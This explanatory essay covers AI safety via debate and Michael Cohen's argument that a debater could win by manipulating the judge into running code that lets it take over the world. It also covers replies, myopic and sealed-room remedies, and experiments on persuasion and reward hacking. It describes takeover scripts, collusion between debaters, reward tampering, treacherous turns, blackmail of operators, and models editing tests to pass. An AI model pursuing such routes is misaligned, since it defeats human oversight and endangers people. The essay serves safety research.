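# Michael Cohen's "The 'AI Debate' Debate" and the replies to it

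## How AI safety via debate is meant to work

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who train them. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a human judge, the judge picks a winner, and training reinforces the winner's behavior. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that honesty would be the winning strategy. In 2020, Michael K. Cohen objected in *The "AI Debate" Debate*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), that a far-sighted debater could also win by tricking the judge into running code that takes over the world and settles the debate in its favor. How serious this risk is depends on what the debaters are rewarded for and how far ahead they plan.

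### Answers that nobody can check

In much of AI training, the system produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Scoring is easy enough when the person could do the task, and it still works when the person can only recognize success. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip, where anyone can see whether the robot landed, though hardly anyone could work the controls. Scoring becomes a problem when the person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even after seeing both.

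*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this kind. An AI agent does a whole research project in quantitative social science and submits a paper with its code. It may have calculated hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then written up only the most surprising one. An expert reading the paper would struggle to notice this, and a scorer who doesn't notice will reward it. Cruder cheating already happens in training on software tasks, where AI systems sometimes learn to edit the tests so that they always pass.

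Debate brings in a second AI system to look for the flaw and point it out. Three terms from reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by reward, help explain what that second system is trying to do. A *reward* is a number that the AI system (the "agent") receives after a step, and the agent learns to maximize the total. An *episode* is a stretch of interaction, such as a single game, whose rewards the agent tries to maximize together. In the chess example in McGill's *Lecture 5* (2026), the agent receives a reward only at the end of the game: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. The *horizon* is the number of future steps whose rewards the agent tries to maximize. A chess program with a horizon of one move would never give up a pawn now for a better position later. Researchers call an agent *myopic* if it maximizes reward only within a short horizon or the current episode.

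In debate, as in chess, the reward comes at the end. The verdict follows the last statement, so a debater can choose its first statement well only if its planning horizon extends to the verdict.

### The game

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
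4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses, and each debater maximizes its own probability of winning.

The judge needs instructions on what to reward, and Irving and colleagues suggest wording such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debaters can be two copies of one neural network, which improves by playing against itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go. To save human time, another model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts and replace the judge in most debates. The debates take place during training, and afterwards the system can stop after step 2 and give its answer.

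Unlike a school debate, the game does not assign sides, so both debaters may defend the same answer and neither has the job of fooling the judge. They are supposed to stay honest because, as Irving and colleagues put it in their central claim, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater who lies to an equally able opponent will usually lose, and training should gradually remove the habit. Irving and colleagues also hope that at equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone, both would tell the truth as convincingly as they could; that ordinary training methods would find something close to that equilibrium; and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures. They say that whether the central claim holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

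### One line of argument for a whole tree

Suppose someone asks where to go on vacation, and one debater, Alice, answers "Alaska." This answer is hard to judge alone, because there may be a better place the judge hasn't thought of. The other debater, Bob, answers "Bali." Bali sounds warmer, and Bob would win if the debate stopped here. Alice replies that Bali won't work because the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, which makes Alaska look right. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater has nothing more to say that could change the judge's mind, and resigns.

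The judge's confidence is a poor signal of when to stop the debate. After Bob's first answer, the judge may have felt sure of Bali because they had forgotten about the passport. After the next statement, they may have felt sure of Alaska because they had never heard of the expedited service.

This debate leaves out many relevant points, such as that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and that Hawaii is warm and needs no passport. All the points, the replies to them and the replies to those form a tree with far too many branches for anyone to read, and the right answer depends on the whole tree. The debate follows a single path from the root to a tip, but that path can stand in for the rest because the debaters chose it. At each turn Bob could have attacked any weak point in Alice's case, and he picked the one most likely to defeat it. If even that attack fails,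 the points he passed over were presumably no better for him. For the same reason, a debater may not switch to a new answer. If Alice had replied to "Bali" with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska, and Bob should win.

All of this assumes that Bob is a strong debater. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, said on the podcast AXRP that a single transcript is evidence for the winner's answer only if the loser raised the relevant criticisms. Barnes thinks debate is valuable mainly for its training signal, because a system trained for a long time to win such games should end up giving correct answers, whatever happened in any one game.

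### What perfect play can decide

Irving and colleagues support the intuition with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a function H that takes a text as input and outputs a single bit, yes or no. H runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length.

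With no debaters, the judge answers the question q alone, by computing H(q). The problems it can solve this way make up the class P. Add one debater, who offers a piece of evidence x, and the answer is yes when

∃x H(q, x),

that is, when there exists an x that makes the judge say yes. These problems make up NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. With a second debater, who replies with y and wants a no, the condition becomes

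∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

Alice needs an x that survives every possible reply y. In the vacation example x would be a destination, y a rival destination, and H a judge who can compare two places. Alice wins only with a place that no rival beats, so the judge learns the best destination in the world after comparing a single pair. Each further statement adds another quantifier, alternating between "there exists" and "for all":

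∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …).

If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. This follows from a textbook theorem that every problem in PSPACE can be written as such a formula, with a polynomial-time H at the end. The formula is true exactly when Alice has a winning strategy.

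Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. There are six primes below 16. Suppose Alice claims there are seven, with four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice must split it again, and she claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the count for 12 to 15. She claims one prime in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15. Bob challenges the second pair, and Alice must say which number is prime. She picks 15. The judge checks that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses. Narrowing 16 numbers down to one took four halvings. For numbers of up to n bits, there are 2ⁿ candidates but only n halvings, and the judge only has to add up Alice's figures and test one number.

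Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect any practical system to solve everything in PSPACE. They also note that it assumes judges who are limited but make no errors, and debaters with unlimited computing power. With realistic debaters, later researchers ran into "obfuscated arguments," long arguments containing an error that neither side can feasibly locate. The theorem also assumes perfect play, and in *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's web announcement of the paper, Amodei and Irving concede that they have no theoretical guarantee that self-play will reach it.

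The notation also assumes that H is a fixed function. Debaters can only make statements, which can change what H reads but not H itself. Later theorists have mostly kept this assumption. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define the judge as a machine that computes a fixed function of the input and the transcript. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier work analyzes the game for a judge that is already known. A human judge fits this description only as long as they do nothing except read and decide.

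### The MNIST experiment and what followed

In 2018 language models were too weak to hold a debate worth judging, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that received only a few pixels of each image. The researchers trained it beforehand on randomly chosen non-black pixels and kept it fixed during the debates. It classified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% of the time from four.

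The two debaters saw the whole picture. At the start, one had to commit to arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. They then took turns revealing one non-black pixel each, until they had revealed six or four in total. They could not lie about a pixel, though the liar could choose misleading ones. The debater whose digit the judge then rated more likely won. In a sample game that OpenAI published, the liar tries to pass off a 5 as a 6 by revealing pixels in the curve along the bottom, and the honest player answers with pixels in the top right corner, where most sixes have none.

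The honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The judge had to choose between only two digits rather than ten, but the scoring offset much of that advantage. Irving and colleagues played out all nine possible lies for each picture and counted it as a win for the liar if any of them worked. Making the liar commit to a digit early also helped the honest player a lot. When the liar could change its claim during the debate, and won if the judge chose any wrong digit, the honest player won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

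This is modest evidence for the central claim. The debaters did not learn; a search program picked their pixels by trying 10,000 continuations before each move. They also had more information than the judge, whereas the method is meant for debaters that think better than the judge.

Later experiments with language models have tested debate in conditions closer to its intended use, with mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that the accuracy of non-expert human judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but did not improve when a single AI advisor argued for one answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used AI models as judges and found gains in three of five pairings of debater and judge.

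The closest work to the 2018 proposal is Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). Kenton and colleagues trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions, with a weaker AI judge that was not trained further. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, against 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for training with an answer key. But they had to cap the length of the criticisms, because in early runs without a cap the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every game, since the judge favored long texts. So in addition to the central claim, debate requires that the truth be hard to refute.

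### Why only one debater can win

Rewarding an AI system for being convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive, and Irving and colleagues admit to the same unease. Rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest would remove the pressure to win by any means, but they rejected this because nobody has a definition of honesty that the judge could apply from outside the debate. The judge would be rewarding the *appearance* of honesty, which two debaters can produce together by telling lies that are consistent with each other.

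Debate relies on Bob wanting to expose Alice, and a shared reward removes that motive. In the vacation example, suppose both recommend Bali, both know that the passport will come too late and that no faster service exists, and each receives a full reward if the judge finds them both honest. Bob then gains nothing by mentioning the passport and may lose his own reward, whereas under the zero-sum rule mentioning it wins him the game.

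Lechner and colleagues have since found cases that seem to point the other way. In their model, the debaters must learn what the judge accepts. For some problems, adversarial debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a bounded number of mistakes. But the cooperating debaters share the goal of making as few mistakes as possible about the truth. Nobody knows how to use reward to give an AI system that goal when the judge can't determine the truth, and debate was supposed to get around that difficulty.

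The zero-sum rule therefore stays, and it gives each debater a strong incentive to win. Bob can win by exposing Alice's lies, but he gains just as much from winning any other way, including by attacking the judge. Irving and colleagues discuss this danger briefly, and Cohen made it central to his argument.

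## Cohen's argument that a debater can win by taking over, and the replies

Cohen published *The “AI Debate” Debate* no later than early July 2020, since a comment from 6 July links to it. The post doesn't number the premises of its takeover argument, but the argument needs four:

1. Each debater acts to maximize its chance of winning the verdict.
2. A capable enough debater can talk the judge into acting outside the debate, for example by running a program.
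3. If a debater's horizon is long enough, taking control of the world and replacing the judge makes the win more certain than any argument could.
4. An opponent with the same aim does not reliably prevent this.

In the vacation example, suppose Alice offers the judge a small script that looks up how long the passport office takes. When the judge runs it, the script looks up the time but also copies Alice onto computers outside the lab. Weeks later she controls enough money and machinery to replace the judge with a program that always names her the winner. This makes her win more certain than an honest case for Alaska would, since the original judge might simply have preferred Bali. The plan benefits Alice only if rewards that arrive weeks later count for her, and one of Cohen's remedies addresses how long a horizon makes a debater dangerous.

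The game stays zero-sum even if a debater takes over. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the two debaters' rewards add up to 1 both after a fair debate and after Alice takes over, since Bob then loses. So Bob has a strong reason to stop Alice, and an equally strong reason to take over before she does. The rewards don't account for what happens to the judge. A takeover also replaces the fixed function H from the complexity theory, so proofs that honesty wins against H no longer apply.

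### Why poor judging worries Cohen less

Cohen had heard others worry that people can't judge arguments far above their own level. He says he doesn't know whether people can, but he sets the question aside because failure there is "not an existential failure mode", meaning it wouldn't wipe out humanity. If the verdicts turn out badly, researchers can change the rules and try again, or give up, whereas a takeover would leave nobody to try again.

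This ranking holds only as long as nobody acts on a bad answer to an important question. Irving and colleagues write that it's fine if a debate ends in an honest admission of ignorance, but that "successful lies could be disastrous." Vojtěch Kovařík, an AI safety researcher who posted about debate on the same forum on 3 July 2020, also warned that many answers look good to a person but have terrible consequences when followed. He would begin with questions for which there are strong reasons, ideally a proof, to believe that debate is safe. A wrong answer about whether a new AI system is safe to release might do as much harm as a takeover, while one about Bali only spoils a vacation. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a later plan for using debate from the UK government's AI Security Institute, limits part of its conclusion to "low-stakes contexts", where no single mistake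 is a catastrophe. Cohen's tinkering seems to need the same restriction.

### Can a debater talk a judge into it?

Cohen refers to the older "AI box" arguments, rather than arguing at length himself, to support the claim that a debater could persuade a judge to do something dangerous. Those arguments are about whether an AI system that can only exchange text with a person could persuade that person to let it out of confinement. Irving and colleagues accept that a strong enough system might.

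In 2020 this was mostly guesswork, but there is now good evidence that AI systems persuade better than people do, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift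 by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a professional fundraiser.

Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their feeling that the partner had lied. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but this does little to weaken Cohen's argument, because a judge only has to believe in a program long enough to run it.

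Still, giving away a few pence is very different from running unknown code, and nobody in these experiments tried to get a participant to break a safety rule. The participants had no training as judges, and the researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Most importantly, the conversations had no opponent to contradict the persuader, and debate is designed to provide one.

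### An opponent with the same aim

Irving and colleagues call talking a judge into something dangerous a "mind hack", and they offer two defenses. The first is to keep statements short, because they think one short sentence is unlikely to be enough for a hack. If Alice needs many statements, Bob gets to speak in between, and he can win by telling the judge what she is doing. The second is for long answers, such as reports. The debaters reveal only small parts of the answer, so one of them can warn the judge about the danger while most of the answer is still hidden.

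The persuasion experiments give some support to keeping statements short. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested AI systems slowed to human speed and limited to about 55 words a message. These systems no longer had a lead over the human debaters, who by then had received eight hours of coaching with the AI that beat them. But they were still about as persuasive as the coached debaters, so short statements reduce the danger without removing it.

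Irving and colleagues aren't satisfied with their own defenses, and describe an "uneasy dichotomy". Debate is safer if both debaters stay honest throughout training, and also if one debater can catch the other when it suddenly attacks the judge. But debaters that have always been honest have had no practice at catching such attacks. The paper describes a similar cycle with ordinary lies, in which both debaters learn honesty and forget how to expose a lie, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training can recover from a run of ordinary lies. Early hacks might also be easy to spot, for instance if the debater that speaks first starts winning every game. Irving and colleagues admit that this doesn't cover a "treacherous turn", where a system behaves well until its first successful hack sets it free.

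They also consider an attack on the software, in which Alice changes the game so that both debaters win forever. They say that Bob could again win by exposing her. But he would also win by keeping quiet, and would then keep winning. Cohen's argument doesn't depend on Bob keeping quiet. He expects that one of the debaters will probably succeed in taking over, even though Bob has every reason to stop Alice.

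Cohen explained why in the comments under *The “AI Debate” Debate*, using an analogy from basketball. Two equally good players stand at opposite ends of the three-point line, and each tries to score first, which stands for taking over the world. The hope is that each time they shoot, the balls collide above the hoop and bounce away. Cohen thinks that if the shot isn't too difficult, someone will probably score.

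Some invented numbers illustrate how good the blocking would have to be. Suppose a debate has ten turns, and an agent with no opponent has a 20% chance in each turn of getting the judge to run its code. The chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If an opponent blocks half of the attempts, the chance per turn falls to 10% and the chance over the whole debate to 65%. If the opponent blocks nine in ten, the chance over the whole debate is 18%. The opponent would have to block about 99.5% of attempts to bring it below 1%. Training also involves many debates, and if the chance is 1% in each, the chance of at least one takeover in a hundred debates is 63%.

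But these numbers, like the analogy, leave out the penalty for a failed attempt. A basketball player loses nothing by missing a shot, whereas a debater should lose the debate if the judge sees through its attempted hack. Two equal debaters each win about half the time by playing fair. If exposure always meant defeat, a debater would gain from trying a hack only if it was more likely than not to work, so neither would try one with a 10% or 20% chance of success.

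This deterrent doesn't work on a debater that is about to lose anyway, because it risks nothing by trying to hack the judge. Irving and colleagues point out that a Go player who is behind will start risky fights, because only the result counts, and they expect the same in debate.

The deterrent also depends on what the judge does after hearing the accusation. Bob might say that Alice's script is malicious and offer one of his own to remove it. Exposing her earns him the judge's trust, which he can then use for his own takeover. Cohen's post similarly says he doesn't think the judge is much less likely to end up trusting one of two debaters than to trust a single chatbot.

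The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained is a mild example, since it won its early games by writing at length. Fooling an AI judge about mathematics is much less serious than taking over the world, but it shows that a system meant to protect the judge will also exploit the judge if that wins games.

### When the debaters have something in common

Cohen assumes that the debaters really are opponents. Kovařík's post argues that debate depends on this opposition, which sensible-looking changes to the rules can undermine. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw in the other's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but with a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will speak up if a confused judge means a draw, but may do better to say nothing if the rules punish both debaters for an inconclusive debate.

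In the comments Kovařík split the problem of making debate work into three parts:

- **A.** The debaters use words to get a human to select them as the winner, and have no other final goal.
- **B.** Given A, they do this by convincing the human that their answer is better. They don't brainwash the human or work together to get a reward for both.
- **C.** Given A and B, they convince the human only of things that are safe and useful.

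Kovařík thought that people who discuss debate often focus on C, and that Cohen's post was mainly about B. Kovařík was willing to rely on the opposing debater for B and C, but not for A. If a lab needs one AI to jam the radio signals that another is using to escape, it has already made a mistake. But Cohen's takeover involves both A and B. It starts with a trick, which falls under B, and ends with no human selecting the winner, which means A has failed too. By Kovařík's rule, a lab therefore shouldn't count on the opponent to prevent the takeover.

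Another commenter doubted that training can make two AI systems into perfect opponents. "Winning the debate" isn't a physical quantity, and a system may learn to pursue something that only coincided with winning during training. For example, the judge might reward a debater by sending one volt down a wire inside it, and each debater might learn to maximize the voltage in its own wire. The two could then get much more than one volt by working together to persuade the judge to open them up and connect both wires to a high-voltage supply.

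Different beliefs can have the same effect. Say one debater believes that a physical constant is 123 and the other believes it is 124. They could agree to build a third AI that measures the constant and declares the winner accordingly. If each is 99% sure of its own figure, each expects a 99% chance of winning instead of 50%, so both prefer this to debating, even though only one can win. Kovařík agreed that this could happen and compared it to two enemies, one of whom wants to eat a piece of chocolate, while the other wants him to eat it because he thinks it is poison.

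Kovařík proposed making the debaters copies of each other, as in self-play, so that they start with the same goals and beliefs. That removes most of these cases and also makes the debaters equally capable. Kovařík noted that this may still not be enough, because some hacks could be easier to carry out than to prevent.

### Christiano on competitiveness

Paul Christiano, who wrote the 2018 proposal with two co-authors, objected to a different part of *The "AI Debate" Debate*, which is the idea that if debate is safe, researchers can try it and see whether it works. His comments are about whether debate is *competitive*, meaning that it produces systems about as capable as those developers train without safety measures.

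Christiano first argued that researchers are still trying to understand which approaches are plausible, so whether an approach would work matters as much as whether it is safe. Cohen conceded the point.

Christiano also thought that debate was unlikely to be safe without being roughly competitive. The honest answers are meant to help people keep a malicious AI in check. If they are much weaker than what the malicious AI can come up with, people are in about the same position as someone trying to supervise a much smarter AI directly. Cohen replied that this mixes up two properties. He wanted to use "safe" for an AI that isn't trying to kill him, and another word for one that can also protect him from other AIs. In his sense, a weak debate system can be safe and useless, and researchers can find out that it is useless by running it.

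The sharpest disagreement was about timing. Christiano wrote that if your AI could easily kill you to win a debate, then "probably someone else's AI has already killed you to take your money." In his view, making your own debaters safe would matter mostly if you were far ahead of everyone else or if progress were very sudden.

Cohen answered that this argument seems to prove too much. It would count against any attempt to make powerful AI safe, because by the time someone had built a safe system around a superhuman prediction algorithm, someone else would already have built an unsafe one. He also thought it likely that, for at least a few months and maybe more than a year, one or two teams would have an AI that could kill everyone while nobody else had anything more valuable than a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

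Another commenter asked whether Google Search was already more valuable than such a worker, and Cohen changed "valuable" to "better at killing" in situations where the AI has to hide what it is doing. The commenter then suggested, as a counterexample, a version of GPT-3 trained to incite violence while keeping deniability. Cohen suspected that when the leading group reached human-level AI, many unskilled workers would still be better at that than the GPT models of the time. After another objection, he lowered his confidence and suggested separate research plans for worlds with and without a large lead.

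Evidence from 2026 counts somewhat against his guess. Hackenburg and colleagues used AI systems from four companies, and in their first experiment AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did. Arguing for a policy is not the same as inciting violence, but several companies already have AI that argues for policies more persuasively than the worker Cohen used as a yardstick, even though none of them yet has the kind of AI he was imagining.

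Christiano restated the timing argument in a milder form, saying that if you can't protect yourself from an AI in your own lab, under conditions you carefully control, you probably can't protect yourself from the AI systems outside it. Cohen replied that a lab that gives its debaters an arbitrarily long horizon isn't carefully controlling the conditions. A leading team that might not survive its own AI if it were careless might be fine if it were careful. That seems right, so the timing argument doesn't justify carelessness in a team that has a lead.

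Christiano's remaining argument would apply even if there were only one AI project on earth. To catch an AI that is only pretending to be well behaved, a lab needs a trustworthy overseer that is about as capable as the AI and can understand what it is doing. Holding the AI back so that the overseer can keep up might work, but Christiano didn't see how to make that stable. Cohen asked why every AI that learns should turn treacherous as soon as it can, and sketched one that would have less reason to. It shows a person messages that help them make predictions, and its reward depends on how accurate the predictions are. The predictions are scored against what *would have happened* if the person had never seen the message, so the AI can't raise its score by using the message to change the world.

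Christiano said that in debate, aligned agents have to guide the training, and that if they aren't competitive, the agent in training will eventually learn to kill you. Cohen took this to mean that only a strong opponent keeps a debater from killing the judge, and he replied with the basketball players. He called it "critically dangerous" to run a debate between two systems that would both kill him if they could get away with it. His own remedies are meant to ensure that a debater has nothing to gain from a takeover.

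## Two proposed remedies: short horizons and a sealed room

Cohen first proposes shortening the horizon, so that anything gained from a takeover would come too late to count. His second proposal, which he prefers, is to lock the judge in a room and end the debate if the door opens.

### A chatbot that prints one word at a time

In *The “AI Debate” Debate*, Cohen first considers the horizon of a single superintelligent chatbot. At each step, the chatbot prints one dictionary word or a digit, and a human operator types text in reply. The chatbot tries to maximize some function of those replies. With a horizon of one step, only the next reply counts.

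Cohen is "pretty sure" that this agent never makes an argument that threatens humanity's survival. It gains nothing from what happens after the next reply, and it can't fit much of a scheme into one word. A word chosen from a dictionary of 200,000 conveys about 18 bits of information, roughly as much as two characters of computer code.

Cohen agrees that such a chatbot is useless. To get a longer message out of it, the operator would have to keep pressing "enter" without typing anything, and the horizon would have to extend to the reply that follows the whole message. An agent with that horizon can plan a good explanation, but it can also plan to take control of the keyboard, which would help it in every later reply within the horizon. Cohen thought a takeover very likely at a long enough horizon and didn't rule it out at a shorter one. He based these guesses on the length of a rebuttal in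 peer review, though he admits it isn't a great anchor.

Longer debates can settle harder questions, but they are also more dangerous because they require longer horizons, since debaters must plan as far as the verdict.

### The tiptoe approach

Cohen suggests starting with a very short horizon and lengthening it slowly until the system just begins to do useful work. He calls this the "tiptoe approach". He admits that it "leaves something to be desired", but he sees a decent chance that all the best safety proposals for human-level AI will contain something like it.

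The approach works only if the system becomes useful before it becomes dangerous. To use invented numbers, if debates about vacations become useful at 50 words and dangerous at 2,000, a lab has a wide range of lengths to choose from. But if debates about another subject become useful at 800 words and dangerous at 500, no length is both useful and safe. Cohen warns that both thresholds may vary wildly between topics, and suggests that a debate about how to stop bad actors from deploying dangerous AI, a question on which people would badly want help, may be especially risky.

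As the horizon lengthens, a lab can see a debater become useful but may get no warning before it becomes dangerous. A debater whose horizon is slightly too short for a takeover has no reason to attempt one, so its good behavior is little evidence of what it would do with a few more steps.

### When the operator goes away

A commenter doubted that even a one-step agent is safe, because a step lasts until somebody types something. If the researchers unplugged the keyboard and went on holiday for a month, the agent would have that month to arrange the reply it wants. It might manipulate its computer's memory to give off cell phone signals and use them to create a superintelligence that controls what gets typed.

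In fact the researchers are only at lunch, but the agent can't be sure of that. If it thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a holiday, it maximizes

W = 0.999U + 0.001V,

where U is its reward if the researchers come back soon and V is its reward if they don't. Suppose both range from 0 to 1. An ordinary message that earns U = 1 and V = 0 gives W = 0.999. A message that also starts building a superintelligence, and so earns V = 1, gives a higher W as long as it lowers U by less than about 0.001. The unlikely holiday can therefore decide what the agent does every day. The commenter added that the agent might also persuade the operator to go away.

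Cohen answered, "In one word??" The agent chooses only which word to print, so it can't choose to run a program that sends phone signals. The commenter had assumed that the agent could print unlimited text, and agreed that a strict exchange of single words is "probably safe, and totally useless."

Cohen's reply settles the one-word case, provided the agent has no other way to act. He conceded that the problem could arise in a system that makes choices about its own computation. The commenter's point still holds for agents that print more than one word. A horizon counted in steps doesn't limit how much an agent can write in one step or how long it can wait for the reply. A debater's statement is longer than a word, so a lab would have to limit both as well.

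### The sealed room

The second remedy lets the debaters plan up to the verdict. It comes from Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a design in Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). In BoMAI, one agent runs on a computer in a sealed room, where an operator reads its messages and types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns a reward of 0. A time limit ends the episode if the operator stays too long.

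The argument that this agent has no use for power outside the room has four steps:

1. The agent chooses its actions only to maximize reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then it has already received all the reward for that episode.
4. So no particular effect on the outside world helps it get more reward.

If Alice, the debater from the vacation example, gives a judge in this room a malicious script, the judge can run it only after leaving, when the debate is over and Alice can't gain anything from it. Cohen calls the older AI box "a box with a giant hole in it" because its operator is free to leave.

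Cohen and colleagues write the objective as the expected reward for the rest of the episode. In slightly simplified notation, it is

V = E[ r(i, j) + r(i, j+1) + … + r(i, m−1) | h ],

where i is the number of the episode, j is the current step, m is the number of steps in an episode and h is everything that has happened so far. The agent follows the plan with the highest V according to the world-model it considers most probable. The sum contains no reward from episode i+1 or later, so the agent won't give up any reward now to gain power for later.

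### What the theorem promises

The four steps describe how the room actually works, but the agent has to learn this, and it acts on what it believes. Cohen and colleagues point out that the agent might come to believe its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, rather than what the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting, after leaving the room, a process that alters the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit the agent's experience equally well.

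Their solution is to make the agent favor world-models that use little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the episode ends, and an agent that believes this has no reason to interfere with the outside world.

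They call a world-model *benign* if the rewards it predicts match some feature of the real world that the agent can't influence through events outside the room during that episode. Their safety theorem is that the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign world-models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. This is what "asymptotically" means in the paper's title. The theorem doesn't specify when the agent becomes safe or how small β must be. For the period before then, they argue informally that the agent should quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

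The proof also assumes that any sufficiently accurate world-model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one (the "Space Requirements Assumption"). As preliminary evidence, the authors took ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard and compared the smallest neural network among the better-than-average entries for each. Tasks with two to four state variables needed layers of 8 to 24 units, and two tasks with 24 variables needed layers of 400 and 1,600 units. This fits the assumption only loosely, since the two 24-variable tasks differed by a factor of four. The authors don't claim that the evidence is conclusive.

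Nobody could run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternative worlds. The authors call it "wildly intractable", but they hope its safety features will carry over to practical systems, much as the theory of perfect play in games came before programs like AlphaZero.

The room is closer to something people could build, and the authors think a nation or large company could afford it. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete walls. A Faraday cage blocks radio signals. The computer is out of reach in the inner concrete wall, so the operator types by interrupting laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the computer's memory is erased and explosives destroy the whole setup. The authors consider the operator's job much safer than coal mining. The hardest engineering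 problem is sound, which could travel through the solid support holding up the glass box.

### Two debaters in the room

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), the journal version of the work, puts two debaters in the room with the operator. Both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. Neither Alice nor Bob then gains anything by luring the judge outside, so this remedy doesn't depend on one of them stopping the other.

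Under this rule, the game is no longer strictly zero-sum, since neither debater wins if the door opens early. A debater who is winning wants the judge calm enough to stay, while one certain to lose doesn't care whether the judge leaves. Both debaters may also want to avoid statements that would alarm the judge, even when the alarm is justified. This is a mild case of Kovařík's worry that penalties for both sides can make a debater keep quiet about a flaw. The authors present the two-debater version but don't extend the theorem to it.

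The sealed room doesn't guarantee true answers either. Cohen and colleagues write that a single agent has an incentive to be convincing, and that it gives correct answers only to the extent that the operator can recognize them. They suggest that operators who discover a mistake could use what they learned to judge the next proposal, and could ask the agent for the best argument that the proposal will fail. Two debaters might help further by exposing each other's errors. But each can still win by manipulating the judge inside the room, and a judge who believes a bad answer will still believe it after leaving.

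An agent that is indifferent to the world outside the room has no reason to protect it. Cohen and colleagues consider whether the agent might blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage there. They answer that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room, because the agent can act outside only through the operator. But the lab asked its question in order to use the answer, and this defense works less well if it does. The room also makes judging harder, because a judge can't call the passport office to check when the passport will arrive.

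### Myopic training in practice

Google DeepMind has since tested a different way of making short horizons useful. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to maximize only the reward for its current step, but include in that reward an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later on. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". At step i the agent maximizes

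rᴵ(i) + rᴬ(i),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. The foresight comes from the overseer, so an agent with a horizon of one step can still learn to carry out long tasks. It has no incentive to set up a trick that pays off at a later step. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current one.

The researchers tested this on *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which bad code could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on separate, high-quality ones, although both methods used the same rewards for each step.

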